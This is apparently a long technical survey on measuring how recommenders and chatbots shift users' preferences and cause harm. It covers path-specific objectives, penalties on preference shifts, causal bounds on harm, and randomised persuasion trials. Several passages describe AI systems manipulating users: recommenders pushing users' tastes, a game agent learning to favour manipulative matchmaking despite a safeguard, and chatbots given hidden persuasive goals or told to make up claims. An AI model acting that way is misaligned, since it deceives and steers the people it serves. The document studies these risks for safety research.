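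Suppose the reader's mood is delicate and the default is the neutral post. We then score both posts as if she were calm, which gives 0.6 for the neutral post and 0.5 for the political one. The agent shows the neutral post, even though the political one would get more clicks.

The default values of Z can come from any of the three sources described earlier. Farquhar and colleagues call these the policy baseline (a trusted policy), the state baseline (a rule for how Z usually changes) and the fixed baseline (Z's present value). If we simulated Z under the agent's own policy and action instead, we would get the ordinary objective.

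A comment on a blog post about the method gives a clear example of it working. A site suggests five posts in a row, and the user leaves as soon as she declines one. She follows each suggestion of a cat post with probability 0.5. She follows the first panda suggestion with probability 0.4, but reading that post makes her so fond of pandas that she follows every later one. Five panda posts get 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, against about 0.97 for five cat posts. An agent that ignores the change in her tastes predicts only about 0.66 clicks from the panda posts, so it suggests cats.

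### The barging example

Farquhar and colleagues test the objective on an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person blocks it, and that person's position is the delicate variable. The agent can push the person into a river, which gives no reward itself but opens the short path.

An ordinary agent barges the person aside and collects 10. With the fixed baseline, the path-specific agent scores its plans as if the person will stay where they are, so barging gains nothing and it takes the long path, collecting 1. If we subtract a penalty of 11 for barging, which the designers left out of the reward, the ordinary agent has −1 and the path-specific agent still has 1.

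In the next experiment, the agent takes a random action 10% of the time, so it sometimes barges the person into the river by accident. The fixed baseline uses the person's present position, so after an accident the agent takes the short path. Its average reward rises to 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty for barging.

Farquhar and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage, since an agent should respond to the world as it is. The flexibility is less reassuring when the delicate variable is what someone wants. A recommender with this baseline wouldn't try to make Bob a conspiracy theorist, but if earlier posts had done so by accident, it would start serving his new tastes. Each change becomes part of the next starting point, as with the stepwise default described earlier.

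### A simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues also ran a simulation designed by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A group of small neural networks recommends articles, and each click earns a reward of 1. Users who click become more loyal, so they visit more often. By assumption, users also become more interested in the topics they see. Every ten steps, the training procedure replaces the worst-scoring networks with copies of the best.

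The researchers treated users' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate, because a service may reasonably win loyalty by being good. In the path-specific versions, the score used to decide which networks to copy was calculated as if users' interests had followed a default. Under the fixed baseline, users kept their starting interests. Under the state baseline, each user's interest in her favourite topic grew slightly at every step. Under the policy baseline, users' interests changed as they would in a simulation where the recommender chose topics at random.

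The experiment used 100 random seeds for each version and measured how far users' interests moved from their starting point. All three path-specific versions slowed this drift compared with ordinary training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as much as it did under ordinary training, and training took less than 15% longer.

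The path-specific objective removed the networks' reward for changing users, but the drift didn't stop. A recommender that predicts well shows people the same topics repeatedly, and in this simulation that alone strengthens their interest in those topics. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift.

Krueger and colleagues' own remedy is to move the networks between different groups of users. This seemed to work at first, but users' interests drifted more slowly only because the networks were learning more slowly. Later, the networks became more accurate and users' interests drifted further.

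### Armstrong and Gorman's objection

In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) argue that an agent may manipulate its user even after the designer has removed its incentive to do so. Their example is a mobile game that chooses new players' opponents to get those players to buy expensive items. A new player who loses to someone with a flashy weapon may conclude that the opponent won because of the weapon, and buy it.

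Suppose a game sells a plain longsword for $5 and an equally good flashy sword for $20. The agent can match the player with an expert who uses either one. Both opponents would teach her that swords are useful, but only the one with the flashy sword would change her ranking of the items. If the designer tells the agent to predict purchases from her original ranking, it predicts that she will buy the cheaper sword whichever opponent she faces. This removes its incentive to choose the opponent with the flashy sword.

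If an equally flashy mace replaces the sword, a player who watches an expert use it also learns how to fight with it. Her skills and ranking therefore change together, as the table shows.

| Situation | Skill learned | Ranking of items | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent has a longsword | sword | original | $5 |
| Opponent has a mace | mace | favours the mace | $20 |
| Imagined case for the mace | mace | original | never observed |

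To score the mace opponent, the agent has to predict what happens in the third row. If it has learned that the ranking determines purchases, it predicts $5. But it may equally have learned that players buy the weapon they know how to use, in which case it predicts $20. Both rules fit all of its data. With the second rule, the agent chooses the mace opponent, as it would have without the safeguard.

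More varied data would help, but Armstrong and Gorman warn that the imagined case may be so rare that the agent learns about it from very unusual people. For example, one player might keep her original ranking but buy the mace because she is an artist and likes how it looks. The agent would then base its approach to every player on her.

The designer could treat the player's skills as delicate too. A commenter on the post points out that the designer could keep adding variables to the protected set, but that each addition makes the agent worse at increasing sales. If the aim is to protect more and more variables, it would be simpler to choose opponents at random.

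In a reply written on their behalf, Everitt and colleagues accepted that an agent can influence a variable without having an incentive to control it. They added "instrumental" to the concept's name to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the problem was worse than side effects, because the agent could learn to act exactly as if it were manipulating the player.

Farquhar and colleagues respond by requiring that a delicate variable also be "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to change it for the worse. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box that comes apart if someone presses the right spots, but not if they fumble with it at random. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions. An agent with no reason to change a stable variable should be safe.

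This answers the objection only for an agent that correctly calculates what the user would do with her original preferences, and then changes her by accident. The agent in the mace example gets that calculation wrong, so its choices still favour manipulation, and stability under undirected behaviour does not protect against that. The designer would need a causal model that separates skill from ranking, and outcome data alone may not be enough to build one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments generally can't identify path-specific effects over several steps without further assumptions, although a designer can compute them in a simulation.

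Stability is also hard to establish, because no finite number of good examples can prove it, while one bad example can disprove it. Farquhar and colleagues describe a user who would be radicalised by the content she finds most interesting. A path-specific agent would show her this content because it suits her present views, and wouldn't count the content's effect on those views against showing it.

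### Penalising the change itself

A designer can instead make the agent's objective account for changes in what the user wants. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting, before deployment, how a recommender would change its users' preferences, and penalising changes that differ too much from ones the designer considers safe.

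They first train a model of users on records of what earlier recommenders showed users and what those users chose. The model estimates a user's next preferences from her history. A formula for how preferences lead to choices then converts these estimates into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the model so that its predictions match her real choices. To test a new recommender, they show its recommendation to the modelled user, add her predicted choice to her history, and repeat.

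They represent preferences and items as vectors, so that an item x is worth u · x to a user with preferences u. If π is the recommender, the distance between the changes it causes and a safe course is

D = Σ E[u_t^π · x_t − u_t^safe · x_t], summed over the steps t.

Here x_t is the item the user chooses under π. The first term is the value of x_t given the preferences she has developed under π, and the second is its value given the preferences she would have had on the safe course. If the item is worth 0.9 to her now but would have been worth only 0.2 on the safe course, that step adds 0.7 to the distance.

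The researchers use two safe courses. In one, the user keeps her initial preferences. In the other, her preferences change as they would with a random recommender. The researchers call these changes "natural preference shifts". They then train a recommender to maximise an equally weighted sum of the chosen items' values under the user's current, initial and "natural" preferences.

The trained agent still has an instrumental control incentive on the user's preferences, since they affect its score. A path-specific agent doesn't try to influence them, whereas a penalised agent tries to keep them close to the baseline. The penalised agent can therefore interfere, as in the sushi restaurant example, by discouraging an interest the user picked up from a friend. Carroll and colleagues recognise this danger and say they don't want a system that actively keeps preferences static.

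### What the simulation found

The experiments tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can directly observe a real person's preferences. Each user's preference was a direction on a circle, and most users started near 130°. The simulation made users choose less randomly around 80° and 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. This incentive to manipulate users was built into the simulation, and it might be stronger or weaker on a real platform.

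The table gives the results for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. The "short-sighted" ones maximise their objective one step at a time, and the others plan ahead using reinforcement learning.

| Value of chosen items by | Short-sighted | Planning ahead | Short-sighted, penalised | Planning ahead, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
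| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| "Natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the recommender that planned ahead drove users to one small region of the circle. It got the most engagement, but users ended up choosing things they would have disliked at the start. With the penalty, engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, but the sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05.

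Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30%, and leaves the penalised recommender with less engagement than even the short-sighted one without a penalty. A company might not accept that loss. The rise in the sum is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum. The rise shows that the training worked, but doesn't show that the sum measures what is good for users. The plots are better evidence, since they show that users' preferences stayed closer to both safe courses.

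The penalised recommender's choices were worth an average of 6.21 by users' initial preferences but only 5.28 by their current ones. This is a mild form of the problem with scoring by initial preferences. It also means that D can be negative, so D isn't a distance in the usual sense.

A real designer would have to rely on the learned model of users, so the researchers repeated the test with recommenders trained on it. They used 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each, 7,500 of them for training. When they evaluated these recommenders on the true simulated users, the penalised one had a sum of 15.52 and the unpenalised one had 3.36, so the method still worked without direct access to users' preferences.

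However, the learned model overestimated the recommender without a penalty. Its estimate of that recommender's sum was 7.17, more than twice the true figure. Its estimate of the chosen items' value by "natural" preferences was 1.48, when the true value was −1.83. The estimates still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but a designer who used them to judge whether the unpenalised system was safe could have been badly misled.

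The method also needs the right formula for how preferences lead to choices. With a deliberately wrong formula, the model predicted choices less accurately. This could help a company notice a wrong formula, because it can check predicted choices against real ones even though it can't check predicted preferences. But real users' preferences probably change in more complicated ways than the simulated ones, for instance because people learn about the world.

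### Is a random feed the same as no recommender?

The penalty depends heavily on the "natural" baseline. Carroll and colleagues would ideally like to know how a user's preferences would develop if she could see all the available content and choose what to look at. Nobody has data on such a user, so they use a random recommender as an approximation because it at least removes the system's control over what she sees.

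But a random feed can also change what the user wants. If most of the videos on a platform are about celebrities, a random selection will mostly show her celebrities. Without a recommender, she might search for a topic, ask a friend or close the app. In this simulation, users also adapt their preferences to what they expect to see, so a random feed changes their preferences by changing their expectations. Under random recommendations, their preferences stayed fairly spread out but drifted in the opposite direction to the push from the unpenalised recommenders. Farquhar and colleagues also found drift under random recommendations, in a simulation with different assumptions about users.

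The choice of baseline can therefore make a recommender's influence look smaller than it is, or show influence where there is none. Suppose a user's opinion would stay at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 with no feed, move to 6 with a random feed, and move to 7 with the actual recommender. Compared with the random feed, the recommender appears to have moved her by 1, when it really moved her by 2. If the company replaced it with a recommender that left her at 5, the same comparison would still show a shift of 1, even though the new recommender hadn't changed her opinion.

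## Estimating the effect from experiments and records

To compare a recommender with a random feed, or with no feed, we need to know what users would have done under the alternative. In the constructed examples, we could compute this from the model. A company or regulator has only experiments, in which it assigns actions at random, and records of what happened when it didn't. Statisticians call a quantity "identified" if we can compute it from the available data and stated assumptions without knowing the full causal model. This table lists the quantities from least to most demanding.

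| Quantity | What we need to know |
|---|---|
| Average effect | the average outcome under each action |
| Expected harm, expected benefit, share of users changed | how each user's outcomes under the two actions go together |
| Harm to one user whose outcome we know | the same, but for users with that outcome |
| Path-specific effect over several steps | how intermediate variables under the two actions go together |

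A randomised trial is enough for the average effect, and the chatbot trials in the next section rely on this. Records can also be enough if the context x includes everything that influences both the agent's choice and the outcome. We then work out the average outcome within each context and weight the contexts by how common they are:

E[Yₐ] = Σ P(x) E[Y | a, x], summed over x.

This also requires "overlap", which means that users in every context sometimes get each action. If an assistant gave a verdict to every user who sounded unsure, its records would contain no unsure users who answered alone, so we couldn't tell how well unsure users would have done without a verdict.

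### Bounds on harm from a trial

Suppose a trial finds that 50% of users are right alone and 80% are right with help. Harm is the share who would be right alone but wrong with help. All of these users are wrong with help, so they can't make up more than 20% of the total. They are also all right alone, so they can't exceed 50%. In the other direction, if more users were right alone than with help, at least the difference would have to be harm. With Y₀ for the outcome alone and Yₐ for the outcome with help,

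max{0, P(Y₀ = 1) − P(Yₐ = 1)} ≤ harm ≤ min{P(Y₀ = 1), P(Yₐ = 0)}.

Here the harm can be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived these bounds by linear programming. They treated the share of each type of user as an unknown and found the smallest and largest harm that fit the data. The bounds are "sharp", so nobody can narrow them without a different kind of data or stronger assumptions. A bigger trial wouldn't help, because it would only measure the 50% and the 80% more precisely.

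We know even less about a particular user. If someone in the trial got the answer wrong with help, the probability that she would have been right alone is the harm divided by 0.2, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Richens and colleagues' printed formula for the upper limit has the ratio upside down and would give 0.4 here, less than the true value of 0.5 for verdicts.

The bounds are more informative when help makes users do worse on average. If 90% were right alone and 70% with help, help would harm between 20% and 30% of users. At least two-thirds of those who were wrong with help would have been right alone. Tian and Pearl apply the same reasoning to lawsuits, where courts have often asked whether an exposure more than doubled the risk of a disease. If it did, and nothing confounds the comparison, the exposure more likely than not caused the disease in any given exposed person who has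 it.

Many outcomes have more than two values, such as a user's confidence on a five-point scale. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives formulas for bounds for these outcomes. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves that closed-form bounds of this kind are sharp for any number of actions and outcomes. Adding the upper bounds for separate pairs of outcomes may still overstate the expected harm, because the worst cases may not all be possible at once.

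### Narrowing the range

To get a single number, an analyst has to assume how being right alone is related to being right with help. Two natural assumptions are that help never misleads anyone, which gives a harm of 0, and that the two outcomes are independent, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. In the yes/no example, the true harm is 0 for evidence and 0.1 for verdicts, so each assumption is right for only one kind of help, even though the trial's results are the same for both.

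Fitting a more elaborate model to the data still requires this choice. Richens and colleagues point to deep learning models that generate counterfactuals, including one that produces the brain scan a patient with multiple sclerosis would have had without the disease. They suggest using such a model to estimate how many years of healthy life she has lost to the disease. But two models can fit every scan equally well and still produce different healthy scans for this patient, just as two environments in the proof of Theorem 4 had the same statistics but different amounts of harm. Researchers have to rely on the model's design or outside knowledge of the disease to decide which is right.

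More detailed data can narrow the range without any such assumption. Kuroki and Cai (2006), in *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'*, calculate the bounds separately for groups with different characteristics and then combine them. Suppose half the questions are on topics familiar to the users, who are right 90% of the time alone and 70% with help. On the other topics, they are right 10% of the time alone and 90% with help. The overall rates are still 50% alone and 80% with help. The harm is between 0.2 and 0.3 on familiar topics and between 0 and 0.1 on the others, so overall it is between 0.1 and 0.2. But some groupings don't narrow the range. If we split the earlier users by whether they sound unsure, the range is 0 to 0.2 in both groups, so it is still 0 to 0.2 overall.

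A second source is records of what users do when they can choose whether to ask for a verdict. Suppose users know exactly when they would be wrong alone, and ask only then. The 50% who answer alone are all right, as are 80% of those who ask, so 90% are right overall. Giving everyone a verdict would lower this to 80%, so at least 10% of users must be right alone but wrong with a verdict. Nobody who answered alone was wrong, so only the 40% who asked and were right could gain from a verdict. Since gains exceed losses by 30 points, losses are at most 10%. The harm is therefore exactly 0.1, which can be calculated only by combining the trial and the records.

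The range widens as users get worse at judging whether they would be right alone. If each user judges this correctly with probability 0.9, the range is 0.05 to 0.15. At 0.8, it is again 0 to 0.2. The calculation also requires the records and the trial to cover the same kind of people, and Dawid and Senn doubted that they do in the medical version.

The same combination can refute the assumption that help never misleads. If that were true, users who choose whether to get help could never succeed more often than users who all get it. The assumption is therefore false if 90% of users succeed when they can choose and 80% succeed when everyone gets help. A lower success rate with free choice wouldn't prove the assumption, because users may have chosen badly.

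### Why path-specific effects are harder

Suppose a recommender can show readers a new feed or a default feed, and half of readers become loyal under each. Only loyal readers become interested in a certain topic, and readers click on the next post only if they are both loyal and interested. To avoid rewarding the recommender for changing readers' interests, the designer scores the new feed as if each reader were as loyal as the new feed makes them, but only as interested as they would have been under the default feed.

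The score depends on which readers become loyal under each feed. If the same half become loyal under both, 50% of readers click in this imagined case. If each feed makes a different half loyal, nobody clicks, because no reader is both loyal under the new feed and interested under the default.

No experiment can distinguish these cases. Assigning the feeds at random shows only that half of readers become loyal under each feed. Even if researchers could set readers' loyalty and interest directly, they would learn only how these affect clicks, which is the same in both cases. They would need to observe the same reader's loyalty under both feeds at once.

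A variable like loyalty is called a "recanting witness" because it must take one value for one route and a different value for another. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved that, assuming no hidden variables and independent noise terms, we can compute a path-specific effect if and only if there is no recanting witness. Farquhar and colleagues cite this result but state the condition backwards. Recanting witnesses are hard to avoid over several steps, because whatever the first action changes can later influence both the variables the designer wants to protect and those she doesn't.

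*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) works through a model with two intermediate variables, which could be loyalty and interest here. The feed can then affect clicks by four routes. We can compute separate effects for the direct route and the route through interest alone, but only a combined effect for the two routes through loyalty.

Even the computable effects depend on an assumption that no experiment can check. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) describes it as independence between variables in different counterfactual worlds. In the earlier example of the political post, a reader's mood after the neutral post would have to be unrelated to how she would respond to the political one in a given mood. That could easily be false, since people who stay calm may also rarely click.

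### Letting users answer first

If harm depends on two outcomes that we never see together, we can try to observe both by having each user answer the question alone, then see the assistant's advice and answer again. With verdicts in the yes/no example, out of every 100 users we would see 40 stay right, 10 go from right to wrong, 40 go from wrong to right and 10 stay wrong. These counts would give a harm of 0.1 and a benefit of 0.4.

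But her second answer isn't the one she would have given if she had seen the verdict straight away. She may be reluctant to change an answer she has committed to. She may also have thought harder about the question than she would have with a verdict in front of her, which could make her better at spotting a wrong one. Suppose users who have already answered reject half of the verdicts that contradict them. Then only 5 in 100 go from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, so accuracy ends at 65%. The design would understate by half both the harm and the benefit of an assistant that gives its verdict at once.

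The researchers can detect some of this by showing a second group of users the verdict immediately. If 80% of them are right, compared with 65% in the answer-first group, then answering first has changed the result. Equal accuracy would be reassuring but not conclusive, because harm and benefit could both have changed by the same amount. A third group that answers twice with no advice in between would also help, since some people change a right answer to a wrong one just by thinking again.

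If the product makes users answer first, none of this is a problem, because the experiment then measures the product's effect as people use it. For an ordinary chatbot, the counts seem more useful as a rough guide than as an estimate of harm, but they are still more informative than accuracy alone.

### Limiting how often a system spoils a right answer

Straitouri and colleagues don't need to see each person's answer both with and without their system, because the system makes people choose from a shortlist. Anyone whose shortlist omits the right label must be wrong, so the researchers can take answers people gave before the system existed and count how often a shortlist would have excluded a correct answer. This method doesn't work for an assistant whose advice users can ignore.

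The system ranks the labels by the probability that an image classifier gives them. It always includes the top label, and includes others if their probability is above a cutoff. To keep the average harm below a limit α, the method tries different cutoffs on n past answers and allows those for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where k is the number of right answers that the shortlists would have excluded. With 1,000 past answers and a limit of 1%, k can be at most 9. With fewer than 99 past answers, no cutoff meets the limit even if k is zero.

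The researchers tested this on a collection of 32,431 answers about noisy pictures with 16 possible labels, leaving out the noisiest pictures, on which people did badly. They used a tenth of the pictures to choose the cutoffs and the rest to check them, and repeated this 50 times with different splits. The cutoffs they allowed usually kept the harm within the limit, and were often stricter than necessary. The researchers acknowledge that the limit covers only the average harm, so some groups could still suffer more.

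All this assumes that a shortlist containing the right label never causes a mistake. A weaker assumption, which an experiment can check, is that people are right at least as often on average when the list is shorter, provided it contains the right label. Some individuals may then do worse with a shorter list, but the number of people who go wrong when the right label is on the list can't exceed the number who would have gone wrong alone on the same pictures. This gives

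P(right alone, label missing) ≤ harm ≤ P(right alone, label missing) + P(wrong alone, label present).

The range of possible harm is often wide. For one set of pictures, people working alone chose the wrong label about 23% of the time, so the harm from a shortlist that almost always included the right label could be anywhere from near 0 to about 0.23.

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, have the human go first. She proposes a set of possible answers, and the AI system then removes some and adds others. The designer sets two targets:

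- if the human's set contained the right answer, the system may remove it in at most a share ε of cases;
- if her set didn't contain it, the system must add it in at least a share 1 − δ of cases.

They prove that the smallest sets meeting both targets use two cutoffs on the probability of each answer, one for keeping the human's suggestions and one for adding new ones. In practice, they estimate the probabilities with a model and choose the cutoffs from past cases. If ε is 5%, for example, the first cutoff would have kept the right answer in about 95% of past cases where the human had included it.

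The table shows how often the final set contained the right answer, followed by the average number of answers in the set.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very noisy pictures, human gives two labels | 80%, 2.00 | 91%, 1.65 | 90%, 1.49 |
| Less noisy pictures, human gives one label | 93%, 1.00 | 98%, 2.27 | 98%, 1.43 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4o, human gives one | 71%, 1.00 | 88%, 4.64 | 90%, 2.84 |
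| Diagnosis with GPT-5, human gives one | 71%, 1.00 | 91%, 1.76 | 91%, 1.59 |

In the first row, the system could remove 5% of the right answers that humans had included and had to recover 70% of those they had missed. It therefore cost about 0.8 × 5% = 4% of cases a right answer and gained one in 0.2 × 70% = 14%, which accounts for the rise from 80% to 90%. (The printed results label the 70% as δ, but the figures work out only if it is 1 − δ.)

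These experiments tested the algorithm more than the collaboration. For the pictures, the "human" set was the labels that several people had chosen most often. For the diagnoses, it came from a rule-based program and synthetic patient records. Nobody used a revised set to make a decision, so we don't know how often a person would have chosen the wrong answer.

Noorani and colleagues also consider people who change their proposals once they know how the system behaves. Their online version adjusts the cutoffs after each case. If the target rate for removing right answers, ε, is 5%, removing one loosens the first cutoff 19 times as much as keeping one tightens it, so the adjustments balance when the system removes one right answer in 20. With a step size of 0.05, the actual removal rate is within about 2 percentage points of the target after 1,000 cases in which the human had the right answer.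 This holds however people's behaviour changes, but someone has to reveal the right answer after every case.

This way of measuring harm can miss a decline in the doctor's own performance. If she comes to rely on the system and stops thinking carefully, her own sets will contain the right diagnosis less often. The system can still meet its 5% limit, because the limit applies only to the right answers she still proposes. Detecting the decline would require a fixed default, such as how well she did before she had the system.

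### When users choose their own settings

In *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) tested whether online platforms' records of the settings that millions of people chose can substitute for a trial. They used four Twitter trials in which a control group never received a feature, while the other group received it by default but could turn it off. Between 1% and 10% of the second group turned it off.

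The trials give the effect on people who kept the feature. Turning it off should leave a user in the same position as someone in the control group, so the whole difference between the two groups comes from people who kept it. If the group with the feature spent an average of 1.9 minutes more on Twitter and 95% of them kept it, the average effect on those who kept it was 1.9 / 0.95 = 2 minutes.

The researchers then ignored the control group and compared people who had kept the feature with people who had turned it off, as an analyst with only records would have to. They made this comparison without adjustment and with three standard methods of adjusting for differences between users. Two of the methods used 12 facts about each user, such as account age, number of followers and privacy settings.

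| Feature | Outcome | Estimates from users' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised phone notifications | time on Twitter | wrong direction |
| Personalised emails | time on Twitter | wrong direction |
| Personalised timeline | time on the timeline | wrong direction |
| Filter for low-quality notifications | blocking of strangers | right direction, 2.5 to 5 times too large |

In the trials, personalisation increased the time people spent on Twitter. But in the records, people who turned it off spent more time there than those who kept it, which made it look as if personalisation reduced use. Perhaps only heavy users bother to change their settings. Or perhaps the people who turned it off were the few who preferred Twitter without it, in which case the records misled the analyst because users had chosen well.

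The weighting method made the two groups similar on almost all of the 12 facts but still gave the wrong answer. An analyst who ran the usual similarity check would have seen no sign of the error. Either Twitter hadn't recorded whatever drove people's choices, or the method didn't use the recorded facts properly.

Milli and colleagues call the underlying problem a "Catch-22". One reason to give users control is that nobody understands their preferences well enough to choose for them, but adjusting for their choices requires that same understanding. They add that this isn't a formal contradiction, and some methods, such as those that use a random nudge towards one option, don't require a full account of why people choose as they do. Still, four failures out of four are a good reason not to trust comparisons between, say, people who turned on an assistant's memory and people who didn't.

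### Using a platform's own adjustments

Cheng and colleagues look for a way to estimate a platform's effect when an outside auditor can't run a trial. This is hard because a recommendation algorithm bases its choices on what people watched before. Two people with the same history will get the same recommendations, so if we adjust for a user's whole history, there may be nothing left to compare.

Their answer is to adjust for less. Let x_t be what someone watches in week t and u_t what the platform recommends. They assume

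x_t = f(x_{t−1}) + g(u_{t−1}) + ξ_t,
u_t = h(x_t) + r(u_{t−1}),

where ξ_t is a random shock, such as a new trend. The function g is the effect that the auditor wants, h describes how the platform responds to viewing, and r describes how far it sticks to its earlier recommendations. In this model, the auditor has to adjust only for what the user watched in the week of the recommendation.

For example, suppose two users each watch 2 hours of cooking videos this week. The platform recommends one video for each hour watched, plus half the number it recommended last week. It recommended 4 cooking videos to the first user last week and 8 to the second, so this week it recommends 2 + 4/2 = 4 and 2 + 8/2 = 6. If users like the second watch an average of 0.4 hours more next week than users like the first, each extra recommendation adds 0.2 hours. The platform never assigned anything at random, but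 past shocks to viewing made recommendations differ between users with the same current viewing, partly as a trial would.

Cheng and colleagues prove that, without assuming particular forms for the functions, an auditor needs large enough shocks in several consecutive weeks, and a platform whose responses to them vary enough, to estimate the effect. If all the relationships are linear, a single shock can be enough, but the auditor must follow users for longer. The estimate would also give a lower bound on the platform's performative power.

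The weak point is the assumption that last week's viewing affects next week's only through this week's. In the example, the second user probably got more recommendations last week because she had been watching more cooking. If she is keener on cooking than this week's 2 hours suggest, she would watch more next week anyway, and the auditor would wrongly attribute that extra viewing to the platform. A trend that lasts several weeks could cause the same mistake. The researchers reply that x_t can include lasting interests, but then the auditor has to measure them, which brings back much of the problem with Twitter's records.

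### Trials with AI agents among the users

Even a randomised experiment can give a biased estimate on a platform where users affect one another, which statisticians call interference. The analysis so far has assumed that a user's outcome depends only on the action taken towards her. But if an assistant helps some people write more persuasive posts, it may also change the opinions of people in the control group who read them. Comparing the groups then understates the effect, because the control group has changed too.

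AI agents with their own accounts make such trials harder to interpret. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, considers trials in which nobody knows which participants are human. Suppose a new feature leads people to write 1 more post a day and AI agents to write 1.5 fewer. If 60% of accounts belong to people and 40% to AI agents, the average effect is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0, and a regulator might conclude that the feature has no effect on anyone.

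The proposed method uses the probability that each account is human. To see why this helps, leave aside interference and divide the accounts into two equal groups, one 90% human and the other 30% human. The average effects are 0.75 in the first group and −0.75 in the second. If people respond alike in both groups, and so do agents, then

0.9H + 0.1B = 0.75 and 0.3H + 0.7B = −0.75,

where H is the effect on people and B the effect on agents. The solution is H = 1 and B = −1.5. We recover the effect on people without identifying a single one of them.

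The paper's method also allows for accounts that influence one another through a network the researchers can't see. It relies on a result that which accounts are human affects total outcomes only through the average mix of people and agents. In a simulated social platform run with language models, standard methods missed the effect on humans entirely, while the new method recovered it accurately. On a real platform, the method would also need good estimates of the probability that each account is human. In the example above, if the second group were really 30% human but the researchers believed it was 50%, they would estimate the effect on people as 1.125 and on agents as −2.625.

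### What an agent believes about its own harm

An agent may have beliefs about how much harm it does. Bellot and colleagues ask how much an observer could infer about those beliefs from the agent's behaviour. They suppose that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world, and define its beliefs as whatever follows from that model. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts how often each outcome follows each decision. This assumption might be reasonable for an agent that has learned by trial and error in the same environment.

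Grounding fixes how often the agent's model predicts a good outcome under each decision, but not how the outcomes under different decisions are related. The agent's beliefs about counterfactual harm can therefore vary over the same range as our own estimates from a trial. If users are right 50% of the time alone and 80% with a verdict, the agent might believe that its verdicts harm nobody, or that they harm one user in five.

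Bellot and colleagues' printed theorem gives a different range, 0.3 to 0.5. Its lower limit is the sum of the two success rates minus 1, and its upper limit is the smaller of the two rates. These are the limits on how often a user would be right both alone and with the verdict. Their own definition of harm allows only 0 to 0.2, so no value in the printed range is a possible amount of harm.

Watching the agent longer wouldn't narrow the range. In this framework, the agent maximises expected utility in its model, so it acts the same whether it believes the harm is 0 or 0.2. An agent that penalised harm might reveal more. If it chose evidence over verdicts when both were right equally often, that would suggest it believed verdicts did more harm.

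The range gets wider if the agent's predictions can be slightly wrong. If each success rate in its model can be off by 5 percentage points, the agent could believe that it harms up to 25% of users. The bottom of the range isn't always zero. If users were right 90% of the time alone and only 70% with the agent's help, a grounded agent would have to believe that it harmed at least 20% of them.

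## What trials of conversational AI have measured

Researchers have run several large randomised trials of chatbots. Most did not write down an SCM, but we can describe their trials in the same terms. The action is whatever the researchers assigned at random, the context includes facts such as a participant's earlier opinions, and the default is whatever the control group got.

### Political persuasion

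*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models, and then rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the researchers instructed each model to argue for a particular position. The action was the persuasive conversation, the context included the issue and the first rating, and the outcome was the second rating. The main default was no persuasive conversation.

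Compared with that default, conversations with GPT-4.5 moved opinions towards its assigned position by an average of 10.5 points. In one experiment, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message from GPT-4.5 instead of talking to it. The conversation moved opinions 3.6 points more than the message did, which implies that the message moved them by about 6.9 points. A campaign deciding whether to contact voters at all would want the 10.5-point figure, while one that already sends written messages would want the 3.6-point figure.

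Some of the effect lasted. A month after participants had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

The researchers also randomised the model's strategy. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Personalising the replies added only 0.4 points. Strategies that led models to make more checkable claims also persuaded people more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim, and Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that information drives much of the effect. This causal explanation is plausible, but they randomised the strategies rather than the number of claims, and a strategy that produces more claims might also make the model sound more confident.

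Many of the claims were false. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other strategies. To test whether falsehoods themselves persuade, the researchers told a version of Llama to make up information. This did not make it more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak.

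Participants discussed politics with the chatbot for nine minutes on average, but few people may choose to do so outside a paid study. If one user in 20 did, a 10-point effect on those users would move the average opinion of all users by half a point.

### Policy, finance and health

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Each participant gave a view on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or compared two fictional health supplements. The researchers then assigned participants at random to one of three conditions:

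- six flip cards that favoured one side;
- a conversation with the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side but instructions not to deceive;
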